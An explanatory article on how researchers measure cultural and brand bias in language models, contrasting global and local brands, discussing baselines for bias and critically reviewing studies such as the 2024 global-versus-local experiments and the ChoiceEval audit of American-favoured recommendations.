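# Global versus local cultural bias in language models and the prompts used to measure it

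## What do "global" and "local" mean, and when is a preference a bias?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, write text in reply to text. People ask these chatbots what to buy, where to travel, what to cook and what counts as normal. Cultural bias in a model is a systematic tilt in its answers towards the products, places or customs of some countries over those of others. Researchers look for it with probes, which are prompts or sets of prompts written to reveal a model's preference. "Preference" here means only a regularity in the answers and doesn't imply that the model wants anything. Much of this research concerns a tilt from local things towards global ones, and the word "global" has at least three meanings in it.

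Suppose a person in Lagos asks a model to recommend running shoes without saying where they live. The model could name Nike. It could name a Nigerian brand such as Keex, which sold sneakers in stores across the city for 59 dollars a pair, according to Africanews' *Nigerian shoe brand entrepreneur moves to create jobs* (2017). It could also recommend a running shop that exists only in Ohio.

Nike is global in reach, since it sells in most of the world. It is also American, and people who complain of a "global" bias often mean that Western or American things crowd out the rest. The Ohio shop is a local business with no such reach, and the model most likely recommended it because it answered as if the question came from the United States. This tendency, the US default, can favour a tiny business as easily as a huge one.

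Published studies do not always separate these meanings. *Global is Good, Local is Bad?* (Kamruzzaman, Nguyen and Kim, 2024) sorts brands by reach, but its four examples of global brands (Nike, Calvin Klein, PepsiCo and Apple) are all American. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues, 2026) sorts brands by the location of their headquarters. An answer of "Nike" therefore counts as pro-global in the first study and pro-American in the second, and neither result shows whether the brand's reach or its origin mattered. Including Adidas and Asics would help distinguish the two, because both are global brands from outside the United States.

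### Reach and ownership

A global brand sells in many countries, and people there recognise it. A local brand sells mainly in one country or region. A glocal brand has worldwide reach but adapts its products to each market, as McDonald's does when it puts beetroot in its Australian burgers. Some marketing scholars define global brands more narrowly. *Global and Local Brands in Developed and Developing Markets*, a review of 44 studies, cites a definition from earlier work in which a global brand also keeps the same name and a similar marketing strategy everywhere. Under that definition, many famous brands would count as glocal instead.

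The subject includes cultural entities and locales as well as brands. A cultural entity is a name, dish, drink, place or similar item that people associate with one culture. Jollof rice is an example, and unlike a brand, it has no owner or sales figures. A locale is a country or region whose facts, laws and customs determine whether an answer is right. For example, an answer that gives the ambulance number in Lagos is either right or wrong, but an answer that names Nike is neither.

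In *Global vs local brands*, Winit, Gregory and colleagues (2014) argued that contrasting "global" with "local" conflates where a brand sells with who owns it. Qantas is Australian-owned and Thai Airways is Thai-owned, for example, but both are global. In a preliminary study with 243 participants and four product categories, the researchers found that people rated global brands above non-global ones whether the owner was local or foreign. Their samples were Thai students responding to scenarios, so the result may not hold for real purchases.

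Ownership still mattered in some categories. According to UNSW BusinessThink's *Would you pay extra to support a local brand?*, an account of the same research, Thai consumers would pay 25% more for Lee jeans than for McJeans, a Thai-owned brand that also sells abroad, and 15% more for a Starbucks coffee than for one from the Thai-owned chain Black Canyon. In tourism and fruit, where Thailand has a strong reputation, they would pay no premium for a foreign airline over Thai Airways or for a foreign fruit juice over the Thai brand Tipco.

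A probe that compares Nike with Keex varies reach and ownership at the same time, along with fame and probably price, so a lopsided result has several possible causes. A cleaner design would add a domestically owned brand that sells worldwide.

### What human shoppers prefer

People's preferences for global or local brands vary by country, so there is no single human preference for models to copy or depart from. The 44-study review contains conflicting findings. One researcher linked a brand's perceived globalness to quality and prestige in Madagascar and India but not in the United States, while two others linked it to quality in Austria but not in Bulgaria. Mandler, Bartsch and Han (2020), in *Brand credibility and marketplace globalization*, compared two countries and found that seeming local helped a brand's credibility more than seeming global in the more globalised market, while both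 helped equally in the market that was still globalising.

Whether consumers prefer local or global brands depends at least as much on the product as on the country. In a Nielsen survey summarised by the marketing news service WARC, 54% of consumers preferred local manufacturers for dairy products, but only 7% did for baby wipes and diapers. Similarly, Zhu (2026) reports in *What foreign brands still win over Chinese shoppers?* that domestic brands dominate Chinese market segments from electric vehicles to electronics, while foreign makers are gaining in chocolate, infant formula and instant noodles. Heinz raised its ketchup sales in China partly by presenting ketchup as an ingredient for Chinese cooking, a glocal strategy.

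Researchers have studied the country-of-origin effect for decades. It is a change in how people judge a product caused by the country it comes from. *Country-of-origin image and consumer brand evaluation* (Oduro, De Nisco and Petruzzellis, 2023) pooled 166 articles with about half a million observations and found a correlation of 0.31 between a country's image and people's evaluation of its brands. Country image is therefore associated with roughly a tenth of the variation in evaluations (0.31 squared). Earlier pooled estimates ranged from 0.19 for the intention to buy to 0.39 for opinions of a product, so origin seems to affect people's opinions of a product more than their intention to buy it.

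In their analysis, studies that told participants only the country produced a correlation of 0.38, against 0.28 for studies that also gave details such as price. The gap did not hold up in a regression that included other factors, so it is only suggestive. But many prompts to models also mention a country and little else, so they may produce a stronger effect than a realistic shopping question would.

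The evidence from Nigeria is thin, and some of it is old. In *Nigerian Consumer Attitudes Toward Foreign and Domestic Products*, Okechuku and Onyemah (1999) used conjoint analysis, which estimates how much each feature matters from people's judgments of whole products. Country of manufacture mattered more than price, and consumers rated the "Made in Nigeria" label below labels from richer countries. In *Consumer ethnocentrism and the purchase decision of electrical wires and cables*, Inoni and Okorie (2024) surveyed 403 owners of buildings in two Nigerian states. Owners who believed in buying Nigerian tended to buy more domestic cables, but perceived value for money had the strongest effect. Inoni and Okorie also remark that Nigerians now buy some locally made shoes. Cables differ from sneakers and the two studies used different methods, so they can't establish a trend, but the 1999 result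 is a poor guide to what a runner in Lagos wants today.

Attitudes to American brands have changed quickly, and a brand's global reach can now attract shoppers while its American origin deters them, which is one more reason for a probe to separate the two. *Know the New America & Beyond* (2025), a bulletin from the polling company Ipsos, reports that people outside the United States expressed about 20 points less trust and intention to buy, on average, when they saw a brand as American rather than global. *More than half of Canadians avoid buying American products* (Newman, 2026) reports a September poll in which 51% of Canadians said they avoided American goods where possible, up from 38% in February 2025. In a separate survey, 55% of Malaysian consumers said they had cut their spending on American brands compared with five years earlier. All these figures are self-reported rather than based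 on sales records.

### Four baselines

A preference is a bias only relative to a baseline, the pattern of answers an unbiased model would give. Researchers can choose from four baselines, but they do not always say which one they used.

Under equal treatment, every brand or region should receive the same share of recommendations, or the same praise. Rienecker and colleagues base their main measure on this standard. They take the top five recommendations from each answer, count how many went to each region, and calculate the logarithm of the ratio between two regions, so that zero means equal shares. For running shoes and the model GPT-4o, the average for American against European brands was 1.48, or about 4.4 American recommendations for each European one. The measure is easy to apply to any topic because it needs no outside data. An odd consequence is that a region with one shoemaker should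 get as many mentions as a region with fifty.

Comparing the models' answers with market share, or with quality where someone has measured it, fixes that problem. Rienecker and colleagues looked up the ten largest running-shoe companies by sales in 2025 and found four American, three European and three Asian ones, a much more even spread than in the models' answers. But counting companies gives the market leader and the tenth-largest seller equal weight, which weakens the check. A baseline weighted by sales would justify more answers naming Nike. Worldwide sales are also a poor guide to the market in Lagos, and a large market share may reflect decades of advertising more than better shoes.

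Fit to the user's setting means that the person can find, afford and use what the model recommends. This is probably what most users care about, but it is the hardest baseline to score because the tester needs data on local stock and prices, and the model needs the user's location. Rienecker and colleagues asked each question in a fresh chat with no background on the user, which suits a test of defaults but shows little about fit.

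The last baseline is what human consumers choose. By this standard, a model is unbiased if it recommends for a place what people there would pick. But people have biases too. A model that matched the Nigerian consumers of 1999 would rate domestic goods lower because of their label, and it would still count as unbiased.

A hypothetical example shows how far apart the baselines can be. Suppose 100 runners in Lagos each ask a model to choose between Nike and a Nigerian brand, and it picks Nike 70 times.

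| Baseline | Supposed fact about Lagos | Unbiased split (Nike–Nigerian brand) | Reading of the 70–30 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | None | 50–50 | Bias towards Nike |
| Market share | Nike outsells the Nigerian brand nine to one | 90–10 | Bias towards the Nigerian brand |
| Fit to the setting | These runners can afford only the Nigerian pair | 0–100 | Strong bias towards Nike |
| Human choices | 70 in 100 local runners choose Nike | 70–30 | No bias |

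All three supposed facts could be true of the same city at once if enough runners choose shoes they cannot afford. The Ohio shop also illustrates the point, because under equal treatment it deserves a mention as much as Nike does, but it is useless to the person in Lagos.

### How researchers question a model

A language model is first trained to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing, much of it from the web. This makes it more likely to produce names that appear often in that writing. Familiarity is how well the model has learned a name from this training, regardless of the brand's reach or quality. Nike is obviously more familiar than Keex. Familiarity affects people in a similar way. A customer in the Keex shop told Africanews that there was no Nigerian sneaker brand to compare it with.

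In the next stage, instruction tuning, developers train the model to follow requests, typically with example answers and ratings of its own attempts. This can change which brands the model names, how many it names, and whether it asks where the user lives before answering. A result from a model that has had only the first stage may not hold for the chatbot that people use.

Chance also affects which brand a model names. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text and, in normal use, draws one at random. The same question can therefore produce Nike once and Asics the next time, so a single answer is weak evidence of a preference. Rienecker and colleagues asked 207 questions about running shoes and repeated each topic five times. Nike was among the top five in 85.9% of GPT-4o's answers, while the most frequent name from Google's Gemini was Brooks, another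 American brand, at 69.8%. A researcher can instead switch the randomness off and take the most probable answer every time. This makes the answers consistent, but a model that favours Nike by only 51 to 49 will then choose it every time.

The simplest way to question a model is to make it choose from a list. Kamruzzaman and colleagues had models fill a blank in a sentence from three options, and shuffled the options because their order can affect the result. The answers are easy to score, but because the list supplies the names, a model may pick a Nigerian brand that it would never have mentioned on its own.

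Free answers come closer to real use because the model has to produce the names, but researchers must then extract those names from the prose. Rienecker and colleagues had GPT-4o extract them five times for each answer, took a majority vote, and merged duplicates by hand. They also dropped any name that appeared in fewer than 5% of answers. After that, no African company, university or city remained in the eight topics they sorted by region, so the comparison could not test for a preference for Nike over Keex.

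A researcher with access to a model's internal numbers can skip the answer altogether. The method is to give the model an unfinished sentence, such as "In Lagos I bought running shoes made by", and read off the probability of each brand as the next word. This picks up leans too small to show in a handful of answers. Long or rare names suffer, though, because models break them into pieces and the probabilities multiply:

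P(Keex) = P(Ke) × P(ex, given Ke)

If those two values were 0.001 and 0.05, the name would get 0.00005, partly because of its spelling. The number also measures what usually comes next in text, which is not quite the same as what a model would recommend, because "Nike" is a likely word in complaints about shoes as well as in praise of them.

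## Do models prefer global brands to local ones?

In 2024, four language models tended to link the phrase "global brand" with praise and the phrase "local brand" with criticism. The link was generally weaker when the prompts named real brands, and three of the four models mostly recommended local brands to buyers who said where they were from. Kamruzzaman and colleagues presented these results at a conference in Miami that November. Audits from 2026 still cite them, although the models are out of date. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and three small models that anyone can download: Meta's Llama-3-8B, Google's Gemma-7B and Mistral's Mistral-7B.

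The study consists of three experiments, all in English, on shoes, clothing, drinks and electronics. The first tests how models describe brands, the second which gifts they suggest for people in rich and poor countries, and the third what they recommend to a buyer from a given country.

### Adjectives for brands and brands for adjectives

The first experiment has 8,728 fill-in-the-blank items. Some give the brand and ask the model to choose an adjective. For example, the model completes a sentence about shoes from "Nike (a global brand)" with "fashionable", "unfashionable" or "alright". The others give the adjective and ask the model to choose the brand. If the adjective is "unfashionable", the options might be "Nike (a global brand)", "Pico (a local brand)" and "a glocal brand". The glocal option is the neutral answer and never has a name.

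Kamruzzaman and colleagues asked ChatGPT for 40 positive, 40 negative and 40 neutral adjectives for each product type. Four people then checked them, and the researchers ended up with nine of each kind. They collected the brands by hand from 15 countries, taking three global and three local names from each. Five of the countries had high income per person, five had average income and five had low income. A brand counted as local if it had no showroom outside its home country. This rule makes sense for shoes but is odd for drinks, which few people buy in a showroom.

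Of the items, 6,524 name a brand and 2,204 use only the label "global brand" or "local brand", as in "The global brand shoes I had were BLANK". The items without names were included to check for the effect of familiarity, which might explain a gap between Calvin Klein and Jaad, a clothing brand in Nepal, but not one between "a global brand" and "a local brand".

### How Kendall's tau works

The researchers summarised the answers with Kendall's tau, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how well two orderings agree. One ordering puts global brands above local ones, and the other puts positive adjectives first, then neutral, then negative. Tau is positive if global brands tend to get the better adjectives, negative if local brands do, and zero if neither does.

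Suppose a model describes ten global and ten local brands as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Positive adjective | Neutral adjective | Negative adjective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global brand | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Local brand | 6 | 1 | 3 |

Matching each global brand with each local brand gives 100 pairs. The global brand has the better adjective in 35 of them, because the 8 positive global answers each beat 4 local ones and the 1 neutral answer beats 3. The local brand has the better adjective in 13 pairs, because the 6 positive local answers each beat 2 global ones and the 1 neutral answer beats 1. The other 52 pairs are ties.

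With so many ties, the suitable version of the measure is tau-b, which corrects for them:

τ = (C − D) / √(B × A)

The 20 answers form 190 pairs, of which 92 differ in adjective (A) and 100 differ in brand type (B). The global brand does better in 35 pairs (C) and the local brand does better in 13 (D). So τ = (C − D) / √(A × B) = 22 / √(92 × 100), or about 0.23.

In this example the model gave local brands a positive adjective six times out of ten, yet tau was higher than GPT-4o's actual score for choosing adjectives. A positive tau means only that global brands fared better than local ones. The paper goes further by concluding that models associate local brands with negative attributes, but a model could describe both kinds positively and produce the same tau.

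Tau can be converted into percentages if we assume that a model never chooses the neutral option, is given equal numbers of positive and negative adjectives, and chooses global and local brands equally often overall. A tau of 0.57 then means that the model picks the global brand for 78.5% of the positive adjectives and 21.5% of the negative ones. A tau of 0.058 means 53% and 47%, a difference few users would notice.

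### What the first experiment found

| Model | All items: choosing an adjective | All items: choosing a brand | Named brands only: choosing an adjective | Named brands only: choosing a brand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.185 | 0.423 | 0.143 | 0.058 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.065 | 0.294 | 0.056 | 0.032 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.082 | 0.037 | 0.089 | 0.001 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.055 | 0.490 | 0.039 | 0.419 |

Across all items, tau was positive and statistically significant for every model in both directions. But with thousands of items, even a tiny effect is statistically significant. Mistral's tau of 0.055 for choosing an adjective is again a split of about 53% to 47% on the simplified reading above.

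The statistical significance of the smallest tau values for named brands is doubtful. By the usual formula, a tau of 0.058 on 1,108 items gives a p-value of about 0.05, and Llama's tau of 0.032 gives about 0.3, but the paper reports p-values below 0.001 for both. The reported p-values could be right if each model answered each item several times, but relying on them would be unwise.

Results varied widely by product. When GPT-4o chose a brand for an adjective, tau was 0.679 for electronics and 0.566 for shoes, but 0.054 for drinks, which is not significantly different from zero. Llama's lowest value was also for drinks (0.165), though it was still significant. A single figure for "brand bias" therefore depends on which products a study includes.

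Mistral also gave 824 invalid answers, about 9% of the total. In more than half of those it supplied no answer, often just writing "blank". GPT-4o gave only 35 invalid answers. The researchers excluded these items, which matters little for GPT-4o but makes Mistral's small scores less reliable.

### The words "global" and "local"

GPT-4o's score (tau) for choosing a brand was 0.570 when the options were bare labels and 0.058 when they were brand names. Its score for choosing an adjective also fell, from 0.394 to 0.143. Llama seems to follow the same pattern when choosing a brand, with a score of 0.294 over all items but 0.032 for the named ones. Mistral is the exception, with a score of 0.419 even when the options had names.

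Kamruzzaman and colleagues treat the results for the bare labels "global brand" and "local brand" as confirmation, because the bias persists when rare names can't be the cause. That is reasonable, but GPT-4o shows most of its bias with the labels, and shoppers ask about products such as shoes and get brand names in response. In ordinary writing, "global brand" usually describes a successful company, while "local brand" can describe anything from a respected family firm to one that failed to expand. A model that has learned this about the two phrases would complete the sentences as GPT-4o did, whatever it had learned about Nike or Jmofs, a Nigerian shoe brand in the test.

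Rienecker and colleagues wrote in their 2026 summary of the study that global brands received many more positive associations. This fairly describes the bare-label results for GPT-4o but overstates the results for named brands, except when Mistral chose the brand.

Even the named items do not test names alone, because every name came with its label in brackets, and the labels for local brands also gave a country. One local option was "Jmofs (a local brand in Nigeria)", while a global option was just "Nike (a global brand)". The bare labels had neither names nor countries, so GPT-4o's drop from 0.570 to 0.058 when both were added could come from either. Research on human shoppers suggests that naming a country can help or hurt a brand, depending on the country, and these opposite effects could cancel out in a single tau for all 15 countries.

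The neutral option may also have contributed to the drop in tau. In the named items, two of the options are specific brands and the third is "a glocal brand", which is marketing jargon. If GPT-4o chose that option for most adjectives, tau would drop even if its remaining answers were as lopsided as before. The paper does not report how often GPT-4o chose each option, so the drop doesn't prove that it judged the named brands alike.

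### Gifts for friends in rich and poor countries

The second experiment leaves global and local brands aside. The user wants to buy gifts, such as shoes, for two friends, one in a rich country and one in a poor country. For each friend the model must suggest either a luxury brand or a non-luxury brand, and the prompt adds that both friends may get the same. The researchers paired the 30 countries with the highest income per person with the 30 with the lowest. (They report 3,844 prompts. Four products and 30 countries on each side would make 3,600, while 31 countries on each side would make exactly 3,844.)

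| Model | Luxury gift for the friend in the rich country | Luxury gift for the friend in the poor country |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.9% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 98.5% | 2.8% |
| Gemma-7B | 100% | 16.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 88.2% | 11.8% |

These gaps are far larger than those in the first experiment. Affordability doesn't explain them, because the friend in the poor country does not have to pay for the gift. If equal treatment is the baseline, all four models are heavily biased.

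However, the prompt names both countries at once, and the country is the only difference between the two friends. The prompt also offers two kinds of gift. Someone who saw this question on a test might well guess that the examiner wanted one gift of each kind, and could then use only the countries to decide who got which. The prompt allows both friends to get the same thing, which weakens the hint but doesn't remove it.

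The figures for Mistral fit this explanation. Its two percentages add up to 100, as they would if it had given one luxury gift and one ordinary gift in every pair. The same is true of shoes, clothing and drinks taken separately, and very nearly true of electronics. Equal numbers of all-luxury and all-ordinary pairs would also produce these totals, but that is unlikely to happen in three product types. Gemma, by contrast, gave every friend in a rich country a luxury gift, so the 16% of friends in poor countries who got one (37% for drinks) must belong to pairs in which both did.

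The order of items in the prompt is another possible cause. The printed prompt mentions the rich country before the poor one and the luxury brand before the non-luxury one. It includes an instruction to ignore the order of the brands, but not the order of the friends. If the researchers used this order throughout, a model that matched the first country with the first brand and the second with the second would produce the same results.

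Asking about one friend per chat would settle much of this. A model that suggested plainer gifts for a friend in Burundi, with no friend in Luxembourg for comparison, would have a bias that could affect an ordinary user. The experiment as run shows that the models associate luxury with rich countries when a prompt contrasts them with poor ones. It probably overstates the difference that someone buying a single gift would see.

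### Recommendations for a buyer's home country

In the third experiment, the user says "I'm from" a country and wants to buy a product such as shoes. The two options are a global brand and a local brand at the same price. The researchers used 772 prompts, one for each combination of the 193 UN member states and the four product types.

| Model | Chose the global brand | Chose the local brand |
|---|---|---|
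| GPT-4o | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 15.0% | 85.0% |
| Gemma-7B | 76.8% | 23.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.6% | 76.4% |

Kamruzzaman and colleagues interpret this as a country-of-origin effect in favour of the buyer's home brands. Gemma is the exception.

GPT-4o's preference depended on the product. Out of 193 countries, it chose the global brand in 2 for shoes, 1 for clothing, none for drinks and 190 for electronics. The table's 75–25 split between local and global brands is an average across these four products, and no single product came close to it.

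The country hardly affected these answers, since only six of the 772 differ from GPT-4o's usual answer for the product. The 193 countries are therefore not independent tests, and the study in effect has only four answers, one for each product. A fifth product could have changed the overall share for local brands to about 60% if GPT-4o treated it like electronics, or to 80% if it treated it like shoes. Adding more countries would not reduce this uncertainty.

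A preference for home brands ought to depend on the country. One would expect it to be stronger for shoes in Italy, which has a famous shoe industry, than in Tuvalu, a Pacific state of roughly 10,000 people that may not have a shoe brand. GPT-4o's answers look more like general advice to buy clothes and drinks from local firms and electronics from big ones. Many people would consider that advice sensible, and a model can give it without knowing anything about the buyer's country.

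This experiment didn't name the brands either, so a model that chooses "a local brand" for a buyer in Nigeria might still prefer Nike to Jmofs.

### Did naming the country cause the reversal?

In the experiments, GPT-4o favoured global brands when it filled in blanks and local ones when it advised a buyer from a named country. The paper concludes that a country-of-origin effect may reverse the global bias.

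The country was only one of several differences between the first and third experiments. In the first, the model had to complete a description, while in the third it had to give advice. The third also set equal prices, phrased the question as a buyer's, and dropped the glocal option. Any of these changes could have shifted the answers towards local brands. With equal prices, for instance, a model might recommend the local brand because the buyer can support a local business at no extra cost. The experiments lacked a control that used the same shopping question without its first sentence.

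In the first experiment, GPT-4o gave somewhat better adjectives to global brands even though the prompts named the local brands' countries. This hints that naming a country may not be enough to remove the preference for global brands. The evidence is weak, because naming the brand's country ("a local brand in Nigeria") is different from naming the buyer's ("I'm from Nigeria").

Changing the task can change a model's answers even when the prompt mentions no country. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) asked 102 models short questions about 42 kinds of brand. The most common answer to "Name a running shoe brand" was Nike, but when the prompt asked for a recommendation, it was Brooks. The most common answer changed in 6 of the 42 categories when "name" became "choose", in 16 when it became "recommend", and in 26 when the model first made recommendations and then had to say which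 it would pick. Models repeated their usual answer to the naming question 89% of the time when asked to name a brand again, but only 31% of the time when they had to pick.

Small differences in wording don't fully explain these shifts. When Parikh reworded the request for a recommendation in two ways on a smaller group of 14 models, the leading brand stayed the same in at least 34 of 39 categories. The shift from Nike to Brooks is not a move from global to local as the 2024 study used those terms, and the new favourites in other categories included Singapore Airlines and Hermès, which are not local businesses either. The results therefore don't show that asking for advice favours local brands, but they do show that a researcher who compares a naming or description task with a recommendation task can't attribute the whole difference to something else in the prompt.

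### What newer models do

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the three experiments on newer models, and training can change recommendations considerably. Parikh followed three openly documented models through their training and found that one stage, in which a model learns which of two answers is better, added 11 to 24 percentage points to the probability of the brands that the 102 models tended to pick. The training examples for that stage contained almost no brands. A 2024 result for GPT-4o is therefore a poor guide to its successors, even if they were trained on much the same text.

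Some 2026 studies test whether newer models favor big brands. In *The Popular Get More Popular*, Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026) put 80 shopping questions in Italian to three assistants that can search the web, including one based on GPT-5.5. The questions covered sport, fashion and beauty, insurance and travel, and produced 19,200 answers. The assistants cited the most popular fifth of brands between 1.4 and 2.8 times as often as the average brand. Turning web search off made little difference, so the models had already learned this bias. The bias weakened when the question included a short description of the buyer's circumstances and budget.

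Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, seem at first to contradict this. They asked six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for up to five brands in each of five categories, and repeated every request 40 times. The models never suggested some very large brands, including Braun and Philips for coffee makers, Black+Decker for drills and L.L.Bean for hiking jackets. A brand's prominence with consumers, as measured by a survey, had little relation to how often the models recommended it or how high they ranked it. For drills and jackets, the models tended to recommend expensive brands such as DeWalt and Arc'teryx.

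The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because they define popularity differently. Monaco and colleagues measured it by the number of Google searches for a brand. Malthouse and colleagues tried several measures besides the survey, and Google searches were the best predictor of a brand's place in the recommendations, with a correlation of 0.63. Both results are consistent with models favouring brands that people look up online, which are not necessarily the largest brands.

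Neither study sorts brands by reach, so neither directly answers the question from 2024. Popularity on Google doesn't show reach, since an insurer that sells only in Italy can be very popular on Italian Google. Still, worldwide reach doesn't guarantee a mention, as Braun and Philips both sell worldwide but appeared in none of 240 lists of coffee makers.

*The Language Blind Spot* (Żatuchin, 2026) comes closest to a new test of global against local brands. It covers 66 brands from eleven countries in northern, central and eastern Europe, ranging from multinationals such as IKEA and Spotify to national or regional firms such as the airline airBaltic and the Slovak bank Tatra Banka. Three models with web search answered questions in twelve languages, such as "Who are the leading companies in [industry] in [country]?" The models rarely named local firms when asked in English but nearly always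 did when asked in the firm's home language. Switching from English to the home language raised the share of answers that named the brand by an average of 80 percentage points for local firms, but only 15 for global and Europe-wide ones.

The tone of the answers changed much less. In the home language, descriptions of local brands became 6.2 points warmer on a 100-point scale, and descriptions of other brands became 9.7 points warmer. Żatuchin's sentiment scores are noisy, but which brands a model chooses is clearly separate from how favorably it portrays them, and the first experiment of 2024 measured only the portrayal.

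*The Language Blind Spot* also has weaknesses. Żatuchin sorted the brands into global and local by hand and works with Rankfor.AI, which develops tools for tracking how AI systems present brands. A swing of 0.80 is large enough that someone with no stake in the market should check it. *The Language of the Question Selects the Market* (2026) offers some independent support. It reports that global suppliers dominated a search assistant's answers in English, while the same model named a local supplier in every run when the question was in the local language.

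When Żatuchin asked about a particular country in English, the models left out most of its local firms. In the third experiment of 2024, models strongly preferred "a local brand" when the English prompt named the country, but the prompt supplied that option. Naming the country in English may not be enough to get a model to mention local brands when it has to come up with the names itself.

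## Which countries' brands and places do models recommend?

American brands, cities and universities dominated the answers when Rienecker and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash for advice without saying where the user lived. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, also favored American options on most topics. The researchers' method, ChoiceEval, sorts names by country, so it can show a preference for American names. Whether this is also a preference for global brands depends on which American names the models chose.

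### How ChoiceEval works

The researchers start with nine types of user, adapted from a marketing scheme that groups consumers by values and lifestyle. Seven types each care most about one thing: quality, price, new technology, health, ethics, convenience or experiences. The other two cover different levels of knowledge and regional or cultural influences.

GPT-4o adapted each type to each of ten topics and wrote 23 questions for every pairing, or 207 per topic and 2,070 in total. *Are They Playing Favourites?*, an earlier version of the study by Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues, gives the example of universities, where the health-minded type became someone interested in student wellness who might ask which universities have programmes for managing stress. The researchers checked all the questions by hand.

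In March 2025, they asked the three models the questions in English, from Sweden. GPT-4o extracted the top five recommendations from each free-text answer by majority vote. A person then checked fifteen questions per topic and agreed with the final list for each one.

The first measure is the share of answers that include the model's favourite, the name that appears most often for that topic. This share depends on how many names could plausibly appear. If there were only eight phone makers and a model drew five at random, each would appear in 62.5% of answers, so Samsung's 97.1% in GPT-4o's answers is less remarkable than it looks. Gemini's favourite for a weekend trip, Asheville, appeared in 30.6% of answers. That is far more surprising, because a model could name hundreds of cities and Asheville is a city of under 100,000 people in the mountains of North Carolina.

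The second measure is the log ratio of the places that two regions took in the top-five lists, with a half added to each count:

L = ln[(American places + 0.5) / (European places + 0.5)]

The added halves prevent a division by zero. With 59 American and 18 European places, for instance, L = ln(59.5 / 18.5), or about 1.17. Raising e (about 2.718) to the power L turns it back into a ratio. Here e^1.17 is about 3.2, so American names appear roughly three times as often as European ones. The researchers averaged L over the nine types of user and tested whether the average differed from zero.

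### What the models recommended

Nine of GPT-4o's ten top recommendations were American, as were seven of Gemini's and seven of DeepSeek's. All three models included Tesla in about 90% of their answers on electric cars, and the hotel chain and university they recommended most often were Marriott and Stanford. The United States was also the travel destination all three recommended most often, though it appeared in only a third to a half of answers. For wine, GPT-4o recommended the United States most often (86.1%), while the other two models recommended France most often.

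The table converts the average log ratios into plain ratios. A value of 3 means three American mentions for each mention from the other region, and a value below 1 means the other region had more mentions.

| Topic | GPT-4o, US to Europe | Gemini, US to Europe | DeepSeek, US to Europe | GPT-4o, US to Asia | Gemini, US to Asia | DeepSeek, US to Asia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric cars | 3.1 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 4.3 | 2.1 |
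| Hotel chains | 3.2 | 5.1 | 3.3 | 11 | 13 | 6.4 |
| Laptops | 143 | 80 | 56 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Running shoes | 4.4 | 4.8 | 3.0 | 7.2 | 6.8 | 9.1 |
| Smartphones | 18 | 12 | 4.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Telecoms | 3.8 | 21 | 4.8 | 140 | 36 | 23 |
| Universities | 8.6 | 12 | 13 | 143 | 42 | 140 |
| Weekend cities | 5.5 | 47 | 0.4 | 15 | 47 | 1.4 |

Most of these ratios differ significantly from 1. The exceptions are the ratios against Asia for laptops and smartphones in Gemini and for smartphones and cities in DeepSeek. According to the paper's discussion, the American lead in GPT-4o and Gemini approached or exceeded seven to one in all comparisons, but the paper's results include ratios of 3.2 for hotels, 2.4 for electric cars and 0.7 for smartphones.

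### Where the huge ratios come from

GPT-4o's ratio of 143 for laptops reflects that it named no European maker often enough to count, not that it named 143 American makers for each European one. The earlier version of the study shows this because Rienecker and colleagues also compared American names with all other names together. GPT-4o's log ratio for laptops was 0.749 against both Asia and the rest of the world as a whole, so all the non-American makers counted were Asian. The log ratio of 4.96 against Europe therefore comes from about 71 American places per type of user, no European ones, and the 0.5 added to each count: ln(71.5 / 0.5) = 4.96. If the researchers had added 0.1 instead, the same answers would have produced a ratio of about 700.

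Asia must also have scored zero for most types of user in GPT-4o's results for telecoms and universities, and in DeepSeek's for universities. Each type of user has 23 questions and so at most 115 places. If one place went to Asia, L for that type of user could not exceed ln(114.5 / 1.5), or about 4.34, and all three averages are higher than that.

A zero can have different causes. Europe has few large laptop makers, so even an unbiased model might name none. But GPT-4o's answers on telecoms contained almost no countable Asian companies, even though China Mobile has more subscribers than any other carrier in the world.

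The researchers' 5% cut-off for rare names also produces zeros, because it removed any name found in ten or fewer of a topic's 207 answers. Twenty European cities could each appear in ten answers, filling 200 of the 1,035 available slots, and the analysis would record no European cities. The cut-off therefore undercounts regions whose recommendations are spread over many names. Mobile carriers in Europe, for example, mostly serve one or a few countries each, while three carriers serve most Americans.

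Gemini's figure for weekend cities shows how much the rule can remove. Its log ratio was 3.86 against Europe, Asia and everywhere outside the United States, so every city counted was American. That is a ratio of about 47, which, with a zero on one side, corresponds to only about 23 recommendation slots per type of user. The other 92 or so slots were either empty, since Gemini often gave no direct recommendation, or filled by cities too rare to count. Gemini clearly favoured American cities, but this figure doesn't establish by how much.

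### One country against the rest of the world

Comparing the United States with one continent at a time makes its lead look larger. If 40% of a model's recommendations are American, 30% European and 30% Asian, the United States has a larger share than either continent, but 60% of the recommendations come from outside it.

The American lead shrinks when American names are compared with those from all other countries together, a comparison that the later version of the study leaves out. Across eleven topics, Rienecker and colleagues found about 3.2 American names for every foreign one with Gemini, 2.6 with GPT-4o and 1.5 with DeepSeek, though DeepSeek's figure did not differ significantly from an even split. No model significantly favored American or foreign names on electric cars. Neither did GPT-4o on hotels, although American chains led European ones by three to one.

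An even split between the United States and everywhere else still gives one country a large share. Whether that share is too large depends on the baseline, and an even split is a strange baseline.

The later version also covers fewer topics. It leaves out airlines, where all three models favoured foreign companies, though only DeepSeek's preference was statistically significant. GPT-4o named almost four foreign airlines for each American one, with Emirates and Singapore Airlines tied for first. The later version also omits dating apps and social media, where the American lead was among the largest, so the choice of topics doesn't obviously exaggerate the result.

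### Sales, tourism and university rankings

Rienecker and colleagues compared the models' answers with outside data to see whether American companies and places lead in the real world too. By their count, the American share of the running-shoe market was well below the American share of the answers. Some of their other comparisons are weaker.

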